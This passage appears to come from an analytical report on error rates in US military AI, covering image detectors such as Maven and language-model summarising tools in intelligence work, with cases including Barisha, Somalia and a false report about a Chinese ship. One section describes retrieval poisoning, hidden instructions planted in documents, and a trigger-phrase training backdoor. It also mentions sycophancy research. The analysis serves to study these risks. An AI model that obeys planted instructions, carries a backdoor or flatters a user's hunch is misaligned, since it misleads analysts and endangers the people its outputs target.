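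A presidential memorandum of 5 June repeated the one-month target. It also made "assurance", meaning work to ensure that AI is reliable, controllable and lawful, one of its four pillars. But Kane and Chaudhry point out that it assigned no office or money to this work. The Pentagon had set a July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which could have provided some evidence of how well the projects worked. It missed the deadline and by mid-August had said nothing about the projects' status.

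Weak testing affects two parts of the formula. If nobody has measured a model, nobody knows what share of its items are wrong, and reviewers who haven't learned where it fails don't know where to look. Kane and Chaudhry warn that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates invite too much deference, and that people learn to distrust and work around a model whose failures nobody has identified. Both excessive deference and distrust can occur in the same unit. Manson's targeter went from doubting the model to routinely accepting its output, and a bad mistake might have made him doubt it again.

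Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas more bluntly that the Pentagon's approach was to sprint as fast as it could with scissors.

### Where supporters disagree

Supporters can accept the formula but dispute its inputs, such as the number of items to review. A system that can process 5,000 targets a day need not send them all to reviewers. Kane and Chaudhry, citing Pentagon data, put the Iran campaign at 13,000 strikes in 38 days. At that average of about 342 a day, the 20 reviewers in the example would have 42 minutes for each. But the first day's count was about three times the average, and reviewers also spend time on targets they reject. To settle the point, outsiders would need to know how many candidates reach a human reviewer on a busy day.

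Another reply is that machines may lower the share of items that are wrong. The methods they replace also produced errors. Manson told Tech Policy Press that in Iraq and Afghanistan the United States had enormous firepower but could not always put it in the right place. She said that poor record-keeping, some of it on paper, infuriated Cukor. If better software cut the share of wrong items from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, a day of 1,000 items would contain five mistakes. Reviewers who caught 80 per cent would let one through, the same number as on the day of 100 items. At 5,000 items, the share would have to fall to 0.1 per cent for the same result.

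This reply needs error rates measured in the conditions where the force will use the software. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that there is a serious case for AI-enabled autonomy in military systems, but warns that developers train these models instead of programming them, so nobody can reliably predict how they will behave in conditions unlike their training. An error rate measured over desert roads may not hold in a port city.

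Supporters could also dispute the share of wrong items that review misses, arguing that easy items need little review and reviewers can spend the time saved on hard ones. Suppose 800 of 1,000 items are easy and get two minutes each. The 20 reviewers then have 64 minutes for each of the 200 hard items, instead of the 14.4 minutes per item that an even split would give. At 5,000 items with the same mix, they have 6.4 minutes for each hard item, still more than twice what an even split would give.

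It is hard to know which items are easy. Sorting by the model's score would not have helped the well-driller, whose truck could score 0.8 as a missile launcher. A building with a complete but outdated file might look even easier. Sorting works if most of the wrong items end up in the hard pile, so the key evidence is how often confident outputs are wrong.

Software could do some of the checking too, so review capacity may not depend only on the number of trained people. A program can compare 5,000 proposed targets with a list of hospitals in seconds and block any that match. This would reduce the share of mistakes that review misses, as long as the list is independent of the target data. If both came from the same database, the same error could appear in both, and the check would miss it.

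The last reply is that people can use the time they save on gathering information to judge it. This reply also disputes the share of errors that review misses, because reviewers would have more time for each item. Cukor's figures imply a 17-fold gain in thinking time, so even if the number of items rose fivefold, each would get more than three times as much attention as before.

But the gain depends on what commanders do with the time saved. They may prefer to act sooner. The Air Force colonel John Boyd described combat as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and the side that completes it faster has an advantage. Manson told Tech Policy Press that Central Command has said AI cuts some processes from days or hours to as little as seconds. Seconds may be enough for a search, but a review that short would mean the force had used the time saved to act faster instead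 of to check the results.

A force can also use the savings to reduce its staff, which is how the Scarlet Dragon exercises measured them. Suppose a headquarters makes the same 17-fold gain, processes five times as many items and keeps a tenth of its analysts. Each item then gets about a third as much attention as before.

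## Errors in automated image analysis

There are few public figures on how often image analysis software makes mistakes that reviewers have to catch, and the best known is from 2024. They show fairly consistently that detectors do well on images like those they were trained on but can fail badly on others.

### How a detector learns

A detector is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. To train it, people draw a box around each object of interest in thousands of images and attach a label such as "tank". The detector takes in an image and returns boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. At first its output is close to random. A training program measures how far the detector's boxes and labels differ from the human ones, then changes each number slightly in the direction that reduces the difference. After many rounds the two sets mostly agree. The builders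 then test the detector on labelled images they had kept out of the training, to see whether it also works on new pictures.

An image-recognition model learns to identify tanks from labelled images, without a written definition of a tank. It learns whatever visual patterns help it reproduce the labels, and these can include the background. If every tank in the training images stands on sand, sand can become part of the pattern. Test images held back from training won't reveal the problem if they come from the same desert.

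Mislabelled training images also cause errors, because the training program treats the labels as correct. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book. Manson told The Wire China that Project Maven first used volunteers from the armed services, whose work was inconsistent. Some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then tried a series of companies, with mixed results. The NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone, and Manson says problems remain.

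Algorithms can be better than people at finding objects in large amounts of data, but they are not necessarily more accurate, according to *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026) from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point.

### What the score means

Training raises the scores of labelled objects and lowers the scores of everything else. These scores may be consistently too high or too low, so a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90 per cent chance of being right.

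A score is calibrated if it matches the share of boxes with that score that are correct. The builders can check this by taking 1,000 boxes scored near 0.9 in labelled images and counting how many are right. If only 700 are, a score of 0.9 means about a 70 per cent chance of being right, and the builders can add a correction that converts 0.9 to 0.7. The correction is valid only for images similar to those used in the check.

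An experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles was far less accurate in one test than its reported confidence suggested. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described the test in 2021, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program did well in perfect conditions. According to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, its training data showed a single missile from an oblique angle, and the Air Force then used the program to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence.

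Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* (2021) quotes a passage in which Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. According to the same passage, better data can be hard to get because a military may have many images of one type, such as overhead pictures, but very few of any other type, since nobody needed them on the battlefield.

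This is a single test, and accounts of it disagree even on the kind of missile (surface-to-surface in Defense One, surface-to-air in HotHardware). The program tested wasn't Maven. Its 25 per cent result is weak evidence of how often other detectors fail, but the test shows that a detector with a high score can still fail when the viewing angle changes.

### Unfamiliar ground, weather and sensors

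Maven's builders had the same problem when they moved their models to new places. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded about 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, because people there walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground, and the objects were different too. Manson puts the Philippine figure at 30 per cent or lower.

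The algorithms failed again in Ukraine in early 2022, when they could not recognise Russian tanks or objects in snow. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. Snow hides the edges and ground colours that a model trained on desert footage may rely on, and Russian tanks had been rare in the wars that supplied the early footage.

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps and its contractors fixed much of this. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* describes how they collected new satellite pictures, including images of the long column of tanks on the road to Kyiv, and pressed suppliers such as Microsoft and Amazon to retrain the algorithms overnight (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The scores rose again, though Manson doesn't say by how much. By May the corps was frequently sending the Ukrainians "points of interest", a term that avoided the word "target". *How the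 U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* reports that, with Maven's help, the corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest (Kraus, 2026).

Supporters of fast deployment can fairly point out that during the war in Ukraine, users found a weakness in the software and developers fixed it within months. But the fix relied on pictures of enemy tanks in that country and season, many of which the corps had to collect after the invasion began. A force that wants to use the software on the first day of a war needs such pictures beforehand. Manson considers this critical, since speed matters most in the opening days.

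To prepare for a war over Taiwan, the US military began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels and train algorithms on them. In the summer of 2025 its developers showed General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson says accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be", despite the enormous amount of data.

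Some of the remaining errors come from the camera. If a drone boat has only one lens, a single drop of sea spray can make it lose track of a ship. More lenses or other sensors can help. Radar, for example, works through cloud, but radar images look very different from photographs, so the detection software has to be trained on labelled radar images.

### Small and hidden objects

A detector can use only the detail an image captures. Suppose the well-driller's truck is 10 metres long and 2.5 metres wide. It takes up about 33 pixels by 8 in an overhead image where each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground. At 3 metres per pixel, it takes up about 3 pixels by 1, and neither a detector nor a person could make out the drilling mast. Many detectors also shrink the image in stages as they process it, merging neighbouring pixels, so a very small object can disappear before the final stage.

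Nets, trees and roofs also make large objects harder to detect by breaking up their outlines. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). This is a practitioner's estimate, not the result of a controlled test. He expects better performance in large offensives, where the targets are in the open. A detection rate measured on exposed vehicles will therefore overstate performance against an enemy who has had time to hide.

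People also miss hidden objects, and software sometimes does better. Kraus reports that during a US raid in Somalia, a Maven algorithm flagged someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. The software processes every part of every frame, while someone who has watched a screen for hours may be looking elsewhere. Manson describes similar finds in Afghanistan. Neither account gives the number of hidden people the software missed, so these examples can't be used to estimate its detection rate.

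### Lookalikes and decoys

The well-driller's truck looked like something else, and the model mislabelled it because its list had no better label. In Ukraine, Maven's algorithms similarly couldn't distinguish working tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, so they were no use for judging the results of a strike. A force that relied on them might have fired at a wreck or counted a destroyed tank as a threat. Developers can add "destroyed tank" to the list, but only after someone has labelled enough pictures of destroyed tanks.

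At sea, a detector may find a ship without being able to identify it. Manson told Bateman that US planners might accept this in a war with China. By her account, they argue that commercial and civilian boats would have had time to leave a certain area, so the force could treat any vessel that remained as hostile. That identification would depend on the assumption that all the civilian boats had left, not on the software. A fishing boat with a broken engine would make the assumption false, and testing the detector would not reveal this error.

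Decoys are objects an enemy builds to look like real targets. A detector trained on photographs responds to shape, shading and surroundings, and a good decoy reproduces all of these. In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in late 2020, soldiers and marines used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to identify an inflatable tank in the open, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The organisers used the inflatable as a stand-in for a real tank, so identifying it counted as a success. In a war, the same identification could lead to a missile strike on a decoy. This one case doesn't show how often decoys fool detectors, and a second kind of sensor might expose some decoys.

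### Old pictures

A detector's output describes the scene at the time the camera took the picture. The date is usually stored in a separate record, which the model may never receive. Software can also stitch pictures from different days into one seamless map. A box around a launcher on such a map does not show whether the picture is an hour old or a year old.

An error caused by an outdated picture wouldn't lower a detector's test score, because the label is correct for the picture. In the earlier model of a mobile launcher, there is only a 14 per cent chance that the launcher is still there an hour after the picture was taken, however accurate the label. Pictures of buildings become outdated over years, as reportedly happened with the school in Minab.

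### The 60 and 84 per cent figures

The most widely quoted test of Maven compares it with human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and the analysts 84 per cent, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's 2024 report of the result. Maven did worse outside deserts because its training data was weighted towards them. Military Times attributes the numbers to Pentagon data and says Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

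These figures are less precise than they look. Retellings differ on whether the task was to recognise tanks or objects in general. "Correct 60 per cent of the time" could mean that Maven found 60 of every 100 tanks, which would not measure false alarms, or that 60 of every 100 boxes it drew were right, which would not measure misses. Or the testers may have pointed to 100 objects and asked for a label, in which case the figure would not measure how well Maven finds objects. The summaries also omit the number of images and the time analysts had for each one.

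The software's advantage is that it can search more images than analysts can in the time available. Suppose an archive contains 1,000 tanks, analysts find 84 percent of the tanks in the images they examine, and software finds 60 percent. If analysts have time to examine a tenth of the archive, they would find about 84 tanks, while software searching all of it would find 600. Manson says the Maven team pointed to scale when people asked whether algorithms were better or worse than humans. Ideally, the team said, software would search areas too large for people, who would then check what it found. The team had also struggled to answer the question because it had no baseline for human performance.

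For pictures that analysts would examine anyway, however, replacing the analysts with software would raise the misses from 16 to 40 in every 100 tanks, on the same reading of the figures. Using both could reduce the misses to about 6 (0.40 × 0.16 = 0.064), but only if their errors were independent. Snow and camouflage make the same tanks hard for both to detect, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

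The test is out of date because developers have since retrained the models. The NGA says its models match or beat human performance, while Manson's 2026 account of the ship detectors is less favorable. Both may be right about different objects and conditions, so a single accuracy figure for Maven would mean little even if it were new.

### Why most flags for rare objects can be wrong

As the threshold example showed, most of a detector's flags can be wrong when other vehicles far outnumber launchers, and the share that are wrong rises as launchers become rarer. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 vehicles in a region are missile launchers. A detector that flags 90 per cent of the launchers and 2 per cent of the other vehicles will flag 45 launchers and 199 other vehicles, so only 45 of its 244 flags, or 18 per cent, are right.

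The general formula is

share of flags that are right = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where *p* is the share of vehicles that are launchers, *d* is the share of launchers that the detector flags, and *f* is the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags. The table keeps the same detector and changes only the number of launchers.

| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
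|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| 500 | 450 | 190 | 70% |
| 50 | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| 5 | 4 or 5 | 200 | 2% |

The top row resembles a laboratory test in which half the pictures show launchers. A developer could truthfully report that 98 per cent of the flags in such a test were right, while a user in the field could find that more than 80 per cent were wrong, even with the same software, weather and terrain.

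The same shift also makes the scores miscalibrated. Suppose a score of 0.9 is correctly calibrated on the half-and-half test, so that a vehicle with that score is nine times as likely to be a launcher as not. In the field, where other vehicles outnumber launchers by 199 to 1, the odds that a vehicle with the same score is a launcher fall to 9 to 199, a chance of about 4 per cent.

Overall accuracy hides the problem. The detector in the example correctly classifies 9,796 of the 10,000 vehicles, or 98 per cent. A program that never flagged anything would correctly classify 9,950, or 99.5 per cent, but would find no launchers.

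If the detector caught all 50 launchers, the share of correct flags would rise only from 18 to 20 per cent. Reducing false alarms would help much more. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.45 per cent. For nine in ten to be correct, it would have to fall to about 0.05 per cent, one-fortieth of the original rate.

The detector is still useful for a search, because an analyst has to check 244 vehicles instead of 10,000 and can find 45 of the 50 launchers. The danger is that the analyst will accept some of the 199 false alarms. If the analyst accepts every real launcher and rejects 95 per cent of the false alarms, the final list contains 45 launchers and about ten other vehicles, so nearly one entry in five is wrong.

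The field evidence fits this arithmetic. More than half of Maven's detections in its early use in Somalia were wrong, according to Kraus. Either poor models or rare objects could explain that error rate, but in both cases the operators had to discard most of the detections.

### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was directed at the compound. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old farm labourer called Barakat was riding home from an olive press with two friends. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on Barakat's vehicle, killing his friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his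 right arm and some use of his left hand.

Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR but never released the results.

If this account is right, the detector correctly found a vehicle, and an accuracy test would count that as a success. If the men were civilians, as Barakat says, the mistake came afterwards, when people decided what the vehicle was and whether it was a threat. No public record shows what the commander saw, how long he had to decide, or whether anyone looked for signs that the men were farm workers.

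The software may still have been very important, because the observers were watching the compound and might otherwise have missed the vehicle. The same detection capability that found a hidden person during the raid in Somalia drew attention here to three men on a road. Better detection gives a force more things to judge, and so more chances to misidentify someone.

### Somalia before and after Maven

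Single cases can't show whether Maven raised or lowered civilian harm overall. Shabibi attempted a broader comparison for Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths from military action. The Intercept published the same study on 18 November 2026 as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Airwars had tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, so Shabibi could compare its records for the two years before December 2017 with those for the two years after. He chose that month because, by Manson's account, it was when Maven reached the country's Baledogle air base.

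The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which relays the study's results. The last row is deaths divided by strikes.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
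| Civilians killed per strike, minimum | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths accompanied the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19 of the 54 additional deaths.

The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous to civilians is fairly weak. The rounded shares imply that about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes harmed civilians, compared with a little over 30 of the 153 later ones. In a standard test for comparing two proportions, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in four. The rise in the number of strikes is much too large to be due to chance, but it has an obvious explanation other than AI.

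In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed an Obama-era rule requiring near certainty before a strike, according to The Intercept (2020). Previously, US forces could attack only those suspected members of al-Shabaab, the main insurgent group, whom they judged a threat to the United States. Afterwards, they could attack anyone they considered a member, with less prior coordination between military and intelligence agencies, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. The administration also let lower-ranking officials approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both strikes and civilian deaths without new software.

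The effects of the new rules and of Maven are hard to separate. The rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strict and loose rules. A month-by-month count could show whether strikes rose in March or only after December, but it wouldn't establish Maven's role. Operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, as Kraus recounts from Manson's book, and it became useful only over time. Maven was delivered in December 2017, but it is unknown when it began to influence strikes, if it did.

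The death counts are also in dispute. Airwars relies heavily on local reports and grades how well sourced they are. Its *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths since 2007 at 91 to 167 in the better-sourced incidents and 244 to 407 in all alleged ones. US forces have confirmed five. The study's counts of 25 and 79 add up to 104, which is above Airwars' low estimate of 91 for better-sourced incidents across the whole campaign, so the study probably includes weaker reports. The think tank New America counted only 6 to 31 civilians killed in 219 strikes during Trump's first term, according to Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025). A comparison over time can still be valid when the totals are uncertain, if the counting method stays the same and local reporting doesn't improve between the two periods.

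Maven's developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the software might have been expected to work well there. Manson reports that the first models' detection accuracy in new terrain was below 30 per cent, and at times below 10 per cent, but Bot Mutiny notes that Shabibi doesn't say those figures apply to Somalia. The military seems to have accepted more risk there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts.

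Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that limited conclusion, but they don't show that Maven caused the additional deaths, and he acknowledges that other factors contributed. He notes that a rise in strikes is consistent with Maven's purpose of finding more targets faster, but it is just as consistent with the looser rules. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

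The largest gap is that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Sometimes it may not know, as it said after the 2024 strikes in Iraq. One of those strikes, in al-Qaim in February, killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, according to Press.lv's *Проект Maven*. A military official later said that Maven's algorithms helped choose targets in that night's operation, which included 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria. The military acknowledged that the strike probably killed al-Rawi and sent his family a letter of condolence.

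## Errors in automated report analysis

To catch a mistake in a language model's summary, an analyst has to find and read the documents behind it, which is the work the tool is supposed to save. When a detector mislabels a truck, the mistake is easier to catch because the analyst can compare the label with the picture.

By 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies used Osiris, a CIA AI tool that writes annotated summaries of public material and answers follow-up questions, according to Fortune (2024). OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* describes how Marines of the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit used generative AI for the first time during a long Pacific deployment, to sort foreign intelligence and alert their superiors to local threats. The CIA has since used AI to write its first report without human involvement, according to Semafor's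 *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026).

### How a model works on reports

A typical tool starts with a search. The software splits every report into passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the user's question in the same way and picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's, perhaps ten out of many thousands. It then gives the model those passages along with the question.

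The model generates its answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word and picks one of the more likely ones. The passages make some words much more probable, so the answers are usually relevant. But this procedure doesn't compare the finished sentence with the passages unless the builders add a separate check.

Summarising works the same way, except that the user often chooses the documents, so no search is needed. When drafting a report in a standard format, the model also receives a template and writes text for each heading and field. It can fill in a field even when the sources contain nothing that belongs there.

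One US task force reportedly used an AI tool to cut the time for writing a spot report, a short message about something just observed, from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. At that rate, an analyst could draft 320 reports in an eight-hour shift instead of 24. These figures don't show whether the reports were accurate. Analysts probably spent some of the 20 minutes rereading the source to get the wording right, so faster drafting can also remove an informal check for errors.

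Other stages of intelligence work have not sped up as much as automated analysis. An analyst may get machine-generated connections between reports in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies' comments, source checks and approval, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*.

### Invented facts and lost qualifiers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes invented details, such as a false name or cargo weight, partly to the way developers score models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 tries, while one that answers "I don't know" never scores. Developers who select for high scores therefore end up with models that guess.

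The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC asked journalists to grade about 3,000 answers that four popular AI assistants gave to questions about the news (*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31 per cent, and major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, in 20 per cent. No public source gives an error rate for military tools, and these figures don't provide one, because the study tested consumer products and newer models make fewer such mistakes.

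Even a low error rate adds up over a report. If each statement independently has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, a report with ten statements has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98¹⁰). With 30 statements, the chance is 45 per cent. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told reporters in 2024 that analysts should treat a generative model as a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but prone to making things up. That advice is harder to follow when reading a report forwarded by someone else than when using the model directly in a chat window.

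Models also drop words such as "possibly". A summary has to be shorter than its source, and a sentence is still grammatical without its qualifier. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. It counted a summary as too broad if, for example, it turned a finding about the patients in one trial into a statement about patients in general. Three of the models wrote overly broad summaries in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, even when instructed to be accurate. The odds of an overly broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people.

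Scientific papers differ from intelligence reports, but both depend on qualifiers. Suppose an analyst gives a 70 per cent chance that a well-driller's truck in a yard is really a launcher, and a 70 per cent chance that it will still be there tonight. If the two are independent, the chance that a launcher will be in the yard tonight is 49 per cent. A summary that reads "a launcher will be in the yard tonight" presents a roughly even chance as a fact. Repeated summarising makes this error more likely. If a qualifier has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each round, it has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving three.

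### Missing reports and repeated reports

A summary can also mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose 40 reports mention the yard, and only one, from an aid worker, says that it belongs to a drilling firm. An analyst asks the tool about rocket activity there, and the tool gives the model the ten passages that most closely match the question. Ten chosen at random would leave out the aid worker's report three times in four, and a search for rocket activity is even less likely to include a passage about drilling.

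Giving the model all 40 reports solves the search problem, but a three-sentence summary may still leave out the one report that differs from the rest. A person who read all 40 might well notice that report. Someone who reads only the summary sees no sign that it was left out, just as a detector draws no box on the screen around an object it misses.

The other 39 reports may also be much weaker evidence than they seem. Intelligence agencies quote each other, so a single informant's claim can appear in a cable, a daily summary, a database entry and a briefing. A tool that retrieves all four may describe them as four separate reports of the same thing.

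The rule for updating a belief shows how much this matters. Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each new source multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the source's report would be if the claim were true:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of independent sources. Suppose the analyst starts with a 10 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 9) that the yard stores missiles, and each source's report is three times as likely if the yard stores missiles as if it does not.

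| Reports found | Chance if all are independent | Chance if all repeat one source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 96% | 25% |

People made this kind of mistake long before language models existed. Between early 2000 and September 2001, US defence intelligence circulated almost 100 reports from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who invented a claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The claim became part of the public case for the 2003 invasion. If an analyst used a tool to summarise what an archive containing these reports said about mobile laboratories, the tool would find many reports that agreed, but nearly all of them would come from Curveball.

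Software also adds a new shared source, the model itself. Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an essay by a writer with experience of assessing intelligence. The writer expects the CIA, the State Department, the armed services and others to rely on the same few models, built from overlapping data. If one model tends to misread a certain kind of document, several agencies could separately reach the same wrong conclusion and take each other's reports as confirmation, which the writer calls "synthetic consensus".

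### Planted documents

The errors described so far are accidental, but an adversary can also cause them on purpose. The simplest way is to publish false documents where the tool will find them. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) chose a false answer to each question they targeted, then added five texts per question to a database of millions of texts. They wrote the added texts so that the search would rank them highly and the model would take its answer from them. The model gave the chosen false answer about 90 per cent of the time.

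An attacker can also hide instructions in a document, such as a line telling the model to ignore other sources. The model may follow them because it receives the user's request and the documents as one stream of text. An attacker may also be able to influence the model during training. *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size* (Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 2025) found that 250 doctored documents in the training data were enough to make models produce gibberish whenever a secret phrase appeared. The largest model tested was much smaller than today's leading ones, and gibberish is easier to notice than a plausible false statement.

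Tools that use public material are the most exposed to deception, since anyone can publish a web page. Planting false information in classified sources is harder, but people who suspect their phone is tapped can lie on it. Human analysts face the same deceptions, though they may notice that a website appeared last week or that its author doesn't exist. A model can use such clues only if the software passes them to it.

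### Agreement with the user's hunch

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. This leads to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 leading models with people giving personal advice and found that the models endorsed the user's behaviour about 50 per cent more often than the people did. The study did not cover intelligence work, but an essay reposted by Ubirata Online warns that tools of this kind could reinforce analysts' biases in the same way.

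A search tool can appear to confirm a hunch even if the model has no tendency to do so. Andrew Moore, a former AI adviser to US Central Command, has given the example of a query about a black pickup that returns 15,000 apparent confirmations. Black pickups are common, so a search of a large enough archive will find thousands of them whether or not the analyst's suspicion is correct. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the results should hardly change the analyst's mind, even though 15,000 matches can look overwhelming.

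The Kabul strike team, which did not use a chatbot, made a similar mistake about a white Corolla. A tool could have helped them by estimating how many white Corollas were likely to appear on an ordinary day. The essay that Head Topics summarises makes a similar proposal, calling for AI to act as a "benevolent antagonist" that looks for the strongest competing explanations and separates facts from inference. Today's models can do this if the user asks, but an analyst who is already convinced or short of time may not ask.

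### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to intercept the ship. The claim was false and had come from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) made the episode public on 18 September in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four unnamed people familiar with it.

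Intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it, and the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the ship's cargo. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) states that the analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Military officials treated the report as regular intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

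Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. Military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely, discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding. CNN's sources described the report as "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

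CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The two may differ little, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Accounts differ on how the classified material reached the chatbot. Most say that the chatbot combined it with public information, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst fed in the mixture. If the analyst chose the material, that choice may have caused part of the error.

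At least ten outlets besides CNN covered the episode, but all of them relied on CNN's investigation, so the coverage is itself an example of one source repeated many times and offers no independent confirmation. Some qualifiers were also lost in the retelling, even though human editors were in charge. CNN described components of a weapons programme, while the headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* refers to "nuclear arms on board".

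### Where the doubt was lost

The public accounts allow a rough reconstruction. The last column of the table is an inference about what could have helped.

| Stage | What happened | What could have kept the doubt visible |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | Hawaii supplied intelligence on the manifest | The exact wording of the cargo entry |
| First use of AI | The chatbot misidentified the cargo | A link from the answer to the passages behind it |
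| Second use of AI | AI put the findings into a standard report | A line stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo |
| Circulation | Officials treated the report as regular intelligence | A call to the analyst or to Hawaii |
| Preparation | Aircraft took off and a boarding team got ready | A review of the source material, which is what stopped the operation |

Nobody outside the military knows whether the chatbot's first answer was hedged. If it said that the cargo "could be consistent with" nuclear components, the analyst or the drafting tool dropped that qualification when writing the report. If the answer was already a flat statement, the analyst had to recognize the uncertainty without any cue from the chatbot. TechRadar notes that it is also unclear whether the analyst knew about the misinterpretation and which checks, if any, took place before the report reached the people planning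 the boarding.

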